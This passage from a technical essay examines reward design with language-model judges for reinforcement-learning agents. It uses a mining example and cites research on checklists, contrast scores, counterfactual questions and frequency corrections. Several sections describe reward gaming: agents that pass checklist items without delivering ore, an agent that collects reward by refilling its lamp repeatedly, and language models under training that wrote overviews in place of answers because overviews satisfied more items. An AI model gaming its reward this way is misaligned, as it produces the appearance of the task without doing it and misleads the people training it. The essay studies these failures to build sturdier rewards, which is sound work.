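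The builder can find such a gap in the logs. If many episodes pass every item except the delivery itself, something else must be stopping the agents, and the builder can look at how those episodes ended. If agents often deliver ore without passing an item, that item is not a prerequisite and does not belong on the list.

Another way to find missing items is to show the judge some failures before it writes the list. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared lists that a model wrote from the instruction alone with lists that it wrote after seeing answers of varying quality and considering how they could fail. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, a model trained with the second kind of list satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the first kind and 71.4% before training. It is less clear whether the second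 kind left out less. People who checked 50 instructions rated those lists as more comprehensive, 82.0 to 74.0, but GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive on 500 instructions, 64.8 to 69.2. In the mine example, seeing a recording that ends in darkness would at least draw the judge's attention to the lamp.

A good example of success may help more. Gunjal and colleagues' score of 32.0% came from lists that a model wrote without seeing a correct answer. When the model could see one, its lists raised the score to 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from lists that people wrote. For an agent playing a game, the nearest equivalent to a correct answer is probably a recording of expert play or a written guide.

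### Testing the list against experience

Nottingham and colleagues' agent, DECKARD, treats Codex's lists as guesses and uses them to choose which item to try to obtain next on the way to its goal. When it first obtains an item, it records what that required and marks the item as verified. If it keeps failing to reach the items that the lists suggest, it explores more widely. In this way it learned to make glass and corrected the recipe. It learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for the same agent without Codex's lists. It also outperformed that agent when the researchers deliberately added requirements to a correct list or removed them.

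DECKARD is robust to wrong lists partly because the agent earns its reward only when the game records an item in its inventory. A wrong list sends the agent to the wrong place for a while, but it cannot trigger a reward for something that did not happen. A wrong prerequisite list can do that if it feeds directly into the reward.

However, DECKARD learns an item's true recipe only once it has obtained the item. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, point out that it does not revise its predictions for items it repeatedly fails to obtain. Their agent, XENON, does so when every action it could use to get an item has failed repeatedly. It discards the item's list of requirements and instead uses those of similar items it has already obtained. If several revisions fail, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent and stops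 counting it as a requirement for other items.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 67 Minecraft goals, in a text version of the game where the agent carries out every command perfectly. The figures are the share of goals with a correct list after 3,000 steps.

| What happens when a list keeps failing | Normal rules | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| XENON revises it from experience | 0.97 | 0.97 |
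| Qwen rewrites it after seeing the failures | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Asking the model to reconsider its list helped very little under the normal rules. A larger model might do better, but a builder should not count a second look by the judge as a test. XENON's accuracy fell to about 0.6 in the full visual game, where its controller often failed at tasks that were possible. A failure there could mean either a wrong list or poor control, and an unskilled agent in the mine would make failures just as hard to interpret.

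### One list or many, and what each item is worth

A single list for the whole task is easy to read, correct and test against logs, but it can be wrong for a particular episode, for example if a flood has closed the usual tunnel. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer was concise, did worse than lists written for each question, because it missed what each question required. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools over several turns of conversation, has a model write a new list for every turn.

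If the judge writes a new list for each episode, it should see only the starting state, because after watching the episode it may fit the conditions to whatever the agent did. The value of each item also changes with the length of the list, from 0.25 on a list of four to 0.1 on a list of ten. For a game with fixed rules, it seems sensible to keep one tested list and let the judge add items only when the starting state is unusual.

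Weighting the items can bring salience skew back. Suppose the judge rates the importance of the five items from 0 to 100 and gives the pick 30, the lamp 10, the ore 60, the open way 50 and the delivery 100. The lamp's weight is then 10/250 = 0.04, down from 0.2 with equal weights, so the lamp hardly affects the score even though it is on the list.

There is little evidence that weights are worth this risk. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, lists that marked items as essential, important or optional gave a HealthBench score of 37.2%, and the same lists without those labels gave 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the minor items were useful. Although these criteria are medical, equal weights are a reasonable place to start.

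Even with equal weights, an average lets other items make up for a missed prerequisite. No amount of ore should make up for an unlit lamp, yet the miner in the dark still scores 0.6. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines an acceptable answer as one that passes every item, but uses a weighted average as the reward. Rewarding the agent only when it passes every item would fit that definition better, but here it would just reproduce the environment reward, which gives a beginner nothing to learn from. An average is a compromise that rewards partial progress, even in episodes that fail.

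### Checks by code and checks by the judge

Code is well suited to checking facts that the game records, such as the amount of oil left, because it takes almost no compute and its result does not depend on how a caption is worded. The judge has to handle items that are hard to define, such as whether the agent chose a safe route. The checklist researchers used both, and had the model write code only where it was highly confident that a program could settle the question exactly. On FollowBench, the combination scored 75.3%, against 73.8% without code and 73.6% without the judge. But when they started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions, removing the code checks raised the score from 51.7% to 55.3%.

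Code can also fail completely if it does not recognise the judge's wording. This happened in a small trial by Hounwanou and colleagues on DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Qwen wrote the plan, and the agent was supposed to work on one step at a time. A program decided when each step was complete by looking for phrases such as "unlock the door". Qwen wrote steps like "Move down to reach the wall", which never matched, so the agent stayed on the first step in every episode of all three runs.

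The agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. The confidence intervals overlap, and both agents trained for only 30,000 steps on a task that usually takes about 500,000, so the trial does not show that the plan did harm. It also does not test a language-model reward, because the researchers switched off the part of their system that adds model scores to the environment reward. It does show how a list can have no effect while everything appears to run normally. A builder can catch this by counting how often each check passes in recordings of successful play. Any check that never passes is broken or does not belong on the list.

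Hounwanou and colleagues suggest using a trained classifier or the language model as the checker, which would handle varied wording better. Using the language model would require an extra call at every step, which was too slow for their computers. If the judge runs the checks, yes-or-no questions are probably safer than marks out of ten. *CM2* requires explicit evidence for each yes or no. It argues that small random differences between marks can change which attempt looks better, and that training then magnifies those differences.

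Steadier answers are not necessarily more accurate, which also matters for the overall judgement in the fifth step. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they attach to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models gave higher numbers than people do for most of them, including "unlikely" and "improbable". When the models also had to explain their answers, each one's answers generally varied less from one attempt to the next, but they were still too high, and the models disagreed more with one another. In a few cases, explaining made the answers worse. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and in one attempt gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

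The request listed the number before the reason, so some models may have chosen the number first and justified it afterwards. That means the result is not a clean test of reasoning before scoring, and it doesn't involve agents. It is still a reason not to treat agreement as proof. If a judge explains itself and gives lamp oil 0.2 ten times in a row, the builder has learned that the judge is consistent, but not that 0.2 is correct.

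### Passing items without doing the job

An agent that trains on a list learns to pass the items, and it can pass many of them without trying to deliver ore. It can match the slow miner's 0.8 by mining one lump, keeping its lamp full and sitting in a clear tunnel until time runs out. That is four times the fighter's score for the same environment return of 0. Delivering the ore would add only another 0.2, so an agent that finds the last stretch difficult may settle for 0.8.

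This can get much worse depending on when the agent is rewarded. An agent that gets 0.2 for every step on which its lamp is lit can collect 60 by standing still for 300 steps. If it gets 0.2 for every refill instead, it can repeatedly burn a little oil and top up the lamp. Rewarding each item at most once per episode prevents both problems.

Unnecessary items let an agent earn reward without making progress. Suppose the judge adds five steps like those in Hounwanou and colleagues' audit, such as facing a wall or checking the map, bringing the list to ten. A courier that ignores the additions passes five items and scores 0.5. An agent that performs all five additions, takes a pick and fills its lamp passes seven and scores 0.7 without going near the ore. The additions reverse the ranking of the two policies, even though the list includes every real prerequisite.

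The checklist researchers saw a version of this in early experiments, where their models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy many of the items. They added an item to every list, with the maximum weight, for whether the response addressed the request directly and without unnecessary material. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, describes a related remedy in mathematics, where added criteria penalise faulty reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss.

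The mining agent needs items that tie each step to its purpose. For example, "lamp filled" could become "the lamp stayed lit while the agent carried ore towards the depot", which an agent sitting in a tunnel cannot satisfy. The new item is harder to satisfy by accident, so it is less useful to an agent that has not yet found any ore. To write it, the builder also has to know what the oil is for, and the judge was supposed to supply that knowledge.

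## Scoring an event against a contrast or a counterfactual

A prerequisite list makes lamp oil count, but it doesn't determine how much a refill is worth. Other remedies try to correct that value by having the judge compare "You refill the lamp." with another event, a neutral or bad state, the same episode without the refill, or the same refill described in different words, instead of scoring it alone.

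| Technique | Question or formula for the mine |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "Which does more to get ore to the depot: 'You kill the troll!' or 'You refill the lamp.'?" |
| Baseline subtraction | score("You refill the lamp.") − score("You wait.") |
| Removal question | chance of delivery with the refill − chance of delivery without it |
| Caption rewriting | average score over several captions of the same refill |

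Researchers have trained agents on rewards from pairwise choices and from baselines. The evidence on removal questions and caption rewriting is indirect and comes from models answering written questions.

### Why a choice between two events keeps the skew

Motif builds its reward from pairwise choices. A judge's tendency to rate every event highly would inflate direct scores, but it doesn't affect these choices because it raises both events equally.

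Drama cancels only if both events have the same amount of it. Suppose the judge's impression of an event is its real worth plus a bonus or penalty for drama. In the mine, let the troll be worth 0.1 with a drama bonus of 0.8, and the refill be worth 0.6 with a penalty of 0.4. These add up to the scores of 0.9 and 0.2 that the judge gave at the start. The difference that drives the choice is then

(0.1 − 0.6) + (0.8 + 0.4) = −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7

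The judge prefers the troll even though the refill is worth more. Collecting more comparisons won't help, since they only give the reward model more evidence of that preference. How often this happens with real judges is an open question. The more dramatic event doesn't always rank higher, since Motif's own ranking put a door opening above every kill.

A builder can reduce the skew by comparing events of the same kind, such as a troll that blocks the tunnel with one asleep in a side passage, or a refill at 5% oil with a refill at 95%. But these pairs can't put trolls and refills on a common scale, because adding a constant to every troll score would leave the predicted choices within the pairs unchanged. The reward model therefore still needs some comparisons across kinds, and those reintroduce the skew.

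The order in which two answers appear can also decide which one a model prefers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models from 2024 pick the better of two AI assistants' answers, then showed them the same 100 pairs in reverse order. The order determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Asking in both orders and recording a tie when the choice changes would remove this error, but about two thirds of Qwen's comparisons would become ties, and the remaining choices could still favour the troll.

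### Subtracting a baseline changes where zero lies

Suppose the judge gives "You wait." a score of 0.15, and the builder subtracts that from every score. The troll now earns 0.75, the refill 0.05 and the delivery 0.65. The fighter's return is 3.75 and the courier's is 0.80, so the ratio between them grows from about 3.2 to 4.7. The gap between a troll and a refill stays at 0.7, because both scores fell by the same amount.

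What subtraction does change is whether an uneventful step pays, and that can decide whether an agent learns at all. *MineDojo* (2022) demonstrates this in Minecraft with MineCLIP, a model that the researchers trained on 640,000 short YouTube clips with their narration. MineCLIP receives the agent's last 16 frames, a goal such as "shear a sheep" and several negative prompts, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". It returns the probability P that the goal is the prompt that fits. With N prompts in total, guessing would give 1/N, so the reward is

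r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

The researchers compared this with using P alone. The figures are success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | P alone | Chance level subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 8.6% | 64.5% |
| Hunt a cow | 0.0% | 83.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.1% | 8.1% |

Both versions use the negative prompts, so the improvement comes from the subtraction and the cut-off at zero. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for milking a cow when the subtraction was used. The researchers added the cut-off because they consider estimates below the chance level too uncertain to use. Another likely reason is that P alone rewards the agent at every step, whatever it does. With four prompts, an agent that wanders aimlessly for 200 steps could accumulate a reward of about 200 × 0.25 = 50. In the sheep hunt, a kill also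 ends the episode, so the agent stops accumulating this reward.

The negative prompts help MineCLIP identify what the agent is doing, but not whether the activity is worthwhile, because a person had already chosen shearing the sheep as the goal. In the mine, contrasting "refilling a lamp" with "fighting a troll" would identify refills more reliably but would not determine how much they are worth.

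In the same experiments, rewarding the raw probability P caused a problem with objects that don't move. An agent rewarded for finding a portal could learn to stare at it from a distance without going closer. Rewarding the change in P since the previous step worked better for static objects. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last P minus the first, so further staring adds no reward. On the four animal tasks, however, this method gave success rates of 7.6%, 0.0%, 1.8% and 0.0%. The best form of subtraction therefore depends on the task, even with the same judge.

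### Removing what the goal and the baseline share

A baseline can also be a text description instead of a number. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to compare an image of the agent with a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It also uses a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's embedding to the goal's should capture the kneeling and leave out everything the two descriptions share.

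Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1. Let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

When α is 0, the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity between image and goal. When α is 1, it ignores every feature of the image that lies off the line, which could include the background but also something relevant. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most values in between worked better than either extreme.

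The researchers tested the method by training agents on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving a car up a hill (MountainCar). For most values of α, agents succeeded every time in CartPole. They did so in MountainCar only after the researchers gave it realistic textures. The baseline hardly changed the shape of the reward in CartPole, but in the textured MountainCar it made the reward rise smoothly with the slope.

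The better-known results from that work don't test the baseline, because the humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with α at 0. For kneeling, the researchers separately compared the rewards with human labels on a set of images. The baseline improved the match, mostly for smaller CLIP models, but they didn't show that it produced a better agent. The evidence on the baseline from trained agents therefore comes from two toy tasks, neither of which involves preparation.

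### Adding a goal to avoid

Driving is a natural test for a negative goal, because a crash is much easier to describe than safe driving. *VLM-RL* (2024) uses a pair of descriptions, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". CLIP compares each with a bird's-eye view of the traffic, and the contrast score is

½ × similarity to the good description − ½ × similarity to the bad one

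The researchers trained agents in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on ten routes. The versions below differ only in the descriptions, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Descriptions | Routes completed | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 93% | 0.02 km/h |
| Good only | 75% | 1.47 km/h |
| Bad only | 77% | 0.94 km/h |

This is good evidence that the contrast helped, but it was one part of the reward. The score only sets a target speed for the car. The reward also depends on the car's actual speed, its position in the lane, its heading and how steadily it drives, plus a bonus for success.

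In the same tests, an agent with a goal-baseline reward completed no routes and averaged 0.20 km/h, but its reward lacked the speed and lane data. LORD, an earlier method that uses only a description of what to avoid, also completed none, but it completed 67% with an added reward for speed. The vehicle data may therefore explain most of the difference between 93% and 0%.

LORD also shows how a negative goal can fail when used alone. Its agent collided in only 9.5% of training episodes, but it averaged 0.08 km/h, and a parked car avoids nearly every accident. In the mine, an agent rewarded for not resembling "a miner lost in the dark" could earn that reward by staying at the depot.

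The wording of the good description is also a risk. "No car accidents" names the event the driver should avoid, and earlier tests found that CLIP-based rewards often stayed high after researchers negated the instruction. "Traffic is flowing freely" would avoid the problem. It also makes sense to test the judge on a recorded failure before training. When *VLM-RL* did this with a side collision, the contrast score from the smallest CLIP model stayed near −0.02 throughout, while the score from the largest fell to −0.14.

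*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still uses contrasting goals as one part of its reward, to assess spatial safety continuously. They suit driving because the dramatic event is also the one that matters, so a judge biased towards salient events still gives useful answers. Rewarding a timely refill of lamp oil is harder, because low oil isn't visually striking until the lamp goes out, and by then it is too late.

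### Asking what would have happened without the event

A removal question asks directly for the difference an event makes to the outcome. In the mine, it could read:

"The agent is carrying ore and has 100 steps to walk. Its lamp has enough oil for 40 steps. It refills the lamp. What is the chance that it delivers the ore? What would the chance be if it walked on without refilling?"

If the judge answers 90% and 30%, the refill scores 0.6. For a side-passage troll that might have followed the agent, the answers could be 55% and 45%, which gives a score of 0.1. Of the four techniques, only this one uses the judge to estimate an event's worth as reinforcement learning defines it. The closest standard quantity is the advantage, which is the expected return after an action minus the expected return from the state in which the agent chose it.

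To answer well, the judge needs a causal model of the mine. It has to know how fast oil burns, what happens to miners in the dark, and what the agent would do next. Text about mines in general won't contain the burn rate of this lamp, so the builder should put such facts in the prompt. Even a judge with the right facts can give misleading scores in several ways:

- **The replacement is unclear.** If the agent would have refilled one step later anyway, skipping this refill changes almost nothing. The question has to specify what happens instead, such as no refill for the rest of the trip.
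- **Several events are each necessary.** The courier needs all three refills. Removing any one makes the delivery fail, so each can earn a full 1.0, and together they earn 3 for a delivery worth 1.
- **One event makes another unnecessary.** If the agent filled two lamps and needed only one, removing either leaves the outcome unchanged. Both score 0, although the agent needed light.
- **The judge knows that the episode failed.** Removing a useful refill from a failed trip still leaves a failed trip. Every good step then scores 0, which gives a beginner nothing to learn from.

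Removing groups of related events helps when several were necessary or one was redundant. For failed episodes, it helps to end the description at the event, so that the judge can't read how the episode ended.

### How well models handle the parts of a removal question

In the car-wash riddle, most models gave little weight to the need for the car. A judge could make the same mistake about the oil. It might estimate that walking on without a refill lowers the chance of delivery only from 90% to 80%, and the refill would then score just 0.1.

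More recent evidence covers some of the necessary skills separately. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each at two effort settings, on several kinds of probability question. One set used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models were told which outcome had occurred, then had to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, but the models' direct answers were on average slightly lower than their forecasts without that knowledge. This is encouraging for a judge that has to imagine a different ending, though Jhang notes that the situations were public and the models may have seen them before.

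Arithmetic is unlikely to be the main difficulty either. When a question set out all the rates, the models' direct answers were close to the correct probabilities. Small models did worse when the numbers were part of a story. In a pilot with four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the story versions were off by an average of 10.9 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29.9. Four problems are too few to measure the size of the effect, but it seems sensible to give the judge the oil level and the distance in a short list rather than in a story.

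Asking for both chances in one request may also help. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but models sometimes give estimates that imply they are. Jhang measured how far the estimate for both events exceeded the estimate for the less likely one. In the same four configurations, this excess was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when each estimate came from a separate request. The comparison can't show why, because a joint request also makes the logical limit easier to see.

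None of these tests involved an agent or measured how much one step contributed to a long task. A builder with a simulator can check that directly by loading a saved state, letting the current policy continue 50 times with the refill and 50 times without it, and comparing the delivery rates. Repeating this for a few dozen states would show whether the differences the judge estimates are roughly right, at least for that policy.

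### Changing the words and keeping the event

Caption rewriting targets skew that comes from wording. A suitable prompt would be: "Write this message in five ways. Keep every fact, add none, and vary only the tone and the length." The judge scores each version, and the agent receives the average score.

Averaging the plain and vivid scores from the earlier wording test gives 0.75 for the troll and 0.35 for the refill. The gap between them falls from 0.7 to 0.4, but the fighter still earns 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, while the courier earns 3 × 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.85. Using plain captions for every event gives the same gap of 0.4 with one call to the judge instead of five.

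A builder can also train the reward model to ignore style. Motif's training rule pulls two captions' scores together when the verdict is "neither", so the builder can add pairs of plain and vivid captions for the same event and label each pair "neither". The training set should also contain captions that look alike but report different events, such as "You refill the lamp with oil." and "You refill the lamp with water.", with a clear preference for the oil. Without such pairs, the reward model could learn to ignore words that distinguish one event from another.

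The rewritten captions have to state the same facts, which is hard. Jhang's tests of framing show one way to do it. Each problem describes a population that is 60% group A and 40% group B. One version gives the two groups' success rates and the other gives their failure rates, but the question in both is the overall chance of success. Because the correct answers are known (43%, 46% and 57%), a researcher can measure how much a model's two answers differ and how far each is from the truth.

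For the mine, the equivalent pair is "The lamp is 5% full. You refill it." and "The lamp is 95% empty. You refill it." The two scores should match. Training for invariance can only fix a mismatch, so a judge could give both captions 0.2 and still undervalue oil. A record of what happened without refills can show whether the scores are right.

### Warning the judge or asking it several times

A simpler approach would be to keep the original question and add "do not be swayed by dramatic events". The closest evidence on this is *CogBias*, which groups 11 types of bias into four families. One family covers information processing and salience, and nominally includes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more common when they are easier to recall. However, *CogBias* measures that family only through the effect of presentation order and states that its benchmark doesn't cover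 availability, so its results apply to salience skew only by analogy.

Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference to order effects. Instructions to think carefully and rely on objective facts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points overall on a separate family of judgement biases. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, but fell from 30.8% to 19.2% on negativity bias. A warning about drama could help, do nothing or make the scores worse, so it needs to be tested.

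The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts stating that vivid or emotionally striking events are easier to recall. One prompt in each pair added that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to frequency. Subtracting the average difference in activations reduced the measured bias in this family by 28.4%, but random directions worked nearly as well, so the method may not be removing a specific bias. Steering also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 10.8 points, and Llama's by less than one.

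Asking for several estimates has a mixed record too. In the main part of Jhang's study, a model gave five estimates in one answer, with a weight for each, and a program calculated the weighted average. Jhang preregistered 45 tests. Some compared this format with a single estimate, and others measured the biases themselves. Eleven of them confirmed an effect. Only one effect clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set as large enough to matter, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred and then had to state the outcome's probability, giving five estimates increased its error by 10.7 points. On the same questions, giving five estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

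The models also differed in how much an irrelevant number influenced their estimates. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means the estimate moves fully with the number, the score with five estimates fell from about 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. These figures are descriptive and not among the confirmed results.

A later experiment measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.05 to 3.88 points. Once the model had given its estimates and weights, using a weighted average instead of a plain one changed the errors by less than 0.07. A better formula for combining the answers would therefore not have prevented the increase in error.

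These tests did not include vivid events or agents. Averaging repeated estimates probably wouldn't make the mine's judge much more accurate anyway, because it can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

### Twenty refills and no ore

Suppose the removal questions work, and the builder uses their answers as fixed scores of 0.1 for a troll and 0.6 for a refill. A delivery still earns 0.8. The table also includes an agent that refills its lamp 20 times and delivers nothing.

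| Policy | Original return | Corrected return | Environment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Courier | 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 3 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.6 | 1 |
| Refiller | 20 × 0.2 = 4.0 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 0 |

The correction puts the courier well ahead of the fighter, as intended, but it also makes refilling the highest-scoring behaviour. Under the original scores, the refiller already outscored the courier but came slightly behind the fighter. Now five refills score 3.0, more than a complete delivery trip. A builder who checks only the fighter and the courier would conclude that the reward was sound.

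A different fixed score for refills won't solve this. If each refill earns x, then n refills beat the courier whenever

n > 3 + 0.8/x

20 refills stay below one delivery trip only if x is less than 0.8/17, or about 0.047. That is less than a quarter of 0.2, which was already too low.

The score of 0.6 was right for an agent with ore, a long walk and little oil, but it should not have been given for every refill. Asking the removal question at each refill would stop an agent from earning reward by topping up a full lamp. But an agent could still pick up ore, stand in the tunnel until the oil ran low, refill the lamp and start again. Each refill would then raise the chance of delivery from 30% to 90%, so 0.6 would be the correct score every time.

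This loop is rewarded because the agent gains 0.6 when its chance of delivery rises and loses nothing when it lets that chance fall. Scoring every step by the change in that chance, including the falls, would subtract 0.6 as the oil burned down. Giving a smaller reward for each repetition would also limit the refiller's total, but it would reduce the courier's reward for its second and third refills, which it needs as much as the first.

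## Correcting scores for how often events occur

The agent that refilled its lamp 20 times earned 12 without delivering any ore, because every refill paid as much as the first. An obvious remedy is to pay less for events that happen often, but "often" can mean three different things:

- Text frequency is how often people write about an event. It shapes what a language model learns in training.
- Environment frequency is how often the event happens across many episodes of the task.
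- The episode count is how many times the event has happened so far in the current episode.

Comparing how often an event appears in text with how often it occurs in the environment shows which events people over-report. The number of times an event occurs in an episode doesn't show how often people report it, but a reward that uses this count can limit repetition.

### Estimating how unevenly people report events

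Suppose an event e happens N(e) times in a sample of play and people mention it M(e) times in a sample of text. Then

M(e) = k × N(e) × ρ(e)

where ρ(e) is the event's reporting rate and k depends only on the sizes of the two samples. A builder can count M(e) in guides to the game and N(e) in the environment's logs. The constant k is the same for every event, so it cancels when the builder compares two reporting rates.

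In the mine, suppose troll fights happen once per 1,000 steps and guides mention them 50 times per 1,000 sentences. Refills happen 30 times per 1,000 steps, and guides mention them 5 times per 1,000 sentences. The ratio of the reporting rates is

(50 / 1) / (5 / 30) = 300

Refills are 30 times as common as fights, but a reader of the guides would think fights are ten times as common as refills. Dividing each text count by its reporting rate corrects this mistake, but it only gives the builder the counts already in the logs. The builder could use the same rates to estimate how often events occur in a second mine that has guides but no logs, provided that people report events there at similar rates.

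The estimate is rough even in the first mine. Guides may describe a refill as "topping up the oil", which a search for "refill" would miss. The event counts in the logs depend on which agent produced them, and a novice may meet fewer trolls than the players who write guides. The guides are only a small part of the judge's training text, most of which the builder probably can't search.

### Why a reporting rate does not correct value

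One apparent correction is to divide the judge's scores by the reporting rates, which would raise the scores for refills and lower those for trolls. The table adds invented figures for deliveries and for bumping into a wall.

| Event | Per 1,000 steps | Mentions per 1,000 sentences | Reporting rate | Score | Score ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll fight | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Refill | 30 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
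| Delivery | 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Wall bump | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

A refill now earns far more than a troll, but bumping into a wall earns the most and delivering ore earns the least. People often mention deliveries because deliveries matter, and rarely mention wall bumps, which don't. Dividing by the reporting rate therefore removes information about value along with the bias.

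The formula corrects beliefs about how common events are, but neither M(e) nor N(e) measures how much an event helps. A builder can still use the rates to choose which events to test. An event with a low reporting rate and a low score could be a refill or a wall bump, so it is a good candidate for a simulator test that compares runs with and without it.

The difference between text and events also affects how a builder should read a probability from a judge. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that a language model's word probabilities are not estimates of how likely events are, partly because of reporting bias. It gives the example of a coin biased towards heads. A model completing a sentence about the toss reflects what people write about coins, and a model giving its best guess should say "heads" every time. Neither gives the coin's true probability, so the paper recommends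 having the model state a number in its answer. For a removal question, the builder should therefore use a number the judge writes, such as "30%", rather than the probability that its next word is "yes". The argument concerns what the numbers mean, so the stated 30% may still be inaccurate.

### Reporting rates that depend on the situation

One reporting rate per event may be too crude. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, trained image classifiers on captions that people had written, and tried to learn what the images contained and not just what people mentioned. For each word, such as "bicycle", their model estimates two things from the image: whether a bicycle is present, and whether a person would mention it. It combines them as

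P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent)

Training fits only the left-hand side, because the captions show only what people mentioned. Afterwards, the researchers can use P(present) on its own.

They tested this on COCO, whose images have both captions and labels for the objects they contain. The captions mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared. Mean average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. On 73 kinds of object, an ordinary classifier trained on captions scored 63.7. Separating presence from mention raised this to 66.8, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the 76.3 achieved by training on the true labels.

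The gain depended on letting each word's chance of being mentioned vary with the image. In a test of predicting which of 1,000 words people used in captions, the ordinary classifier scored 34.0. Giving each word a fixed mention rate raised the score only to 34.3, while rates that varied with the image raised it to 36.3.

The same problem could arise with lamp oil. Suppose one of the 30 refills happens when the lamp is about to go out, and it gets four of the five mentions. The other 29 share one mention. The reporting rate for the emergency refill is then 4, which is 116 times the rate of 1/29, or about 0.03, for each of the others. An average rate for all refills would hide this difference. A judge that learned from this text might associate refills with emergencies and undervalue the regular refilling that prevents them.

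### Removing a model's preference for common answers

Other methods correct for text frequency without counting text. They measure which answers a language model tends to give before it has any relevant information. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 is biased towards answers that are common in its training data. When it sorted articles into 14 equally common classes, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

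Contextual calibration replaces the input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. It then divides the answer probabilities for real inputs by these baselines. In one test of whether film reviews were positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, although it contains no opinion. Calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points on various tasks.

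This does not help with salience skew if the judge answers yes or no. Suppose the question is "Did this help to deliver ore?", and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the troll, 20% for the refill and 60% for the baseline, "N/A". For the troll, dividing by the baseline gives 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for "yes" and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for "no". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "yes" 86%. The same calculation gives 14% for the refill, so the troll still scores much higher. The order can't change, because the method multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor for every event.

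Contextual calibration works when a model ranks inputs well but uses the wrong threshold to choose between answers. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, raising the probability required to call a review positive from 50% to 68% made GPT-3 94% accurate. Changing the threshold doesn't correct salience skew, because the ranking itself is wrong.

A related method can change the ranking, because it treats the events as the possible answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, divide the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short, general prompt:

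score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | general prompt)

For the mine, the question could be "The miner delivered the ore because", and the general prompt could be just "because". The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | After the question | After "because" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it killed the troll" | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| "it refilled the lamp" | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 4 |

After the question, killing the troll is five times as probable as the refill, but only because people write about killing trolls more often. The question multiplies the refill's probability by four and the troll's by only two, so the refill gets the higher corrected score.

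The method had mixed results with the largest GPT-3 model. Compared with choosing the most probable answer, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, a test of causes and effects, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions.

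Holtzman and colleagues want to adjust for reporting bias, among other problems, but warn that the score is still subject to the model's biases. The score also measures how strongly words go together, not whether something caused a delivery, so "It reached the depot" would probably get a very high ratio in the mine, whatever had made the trip possible.

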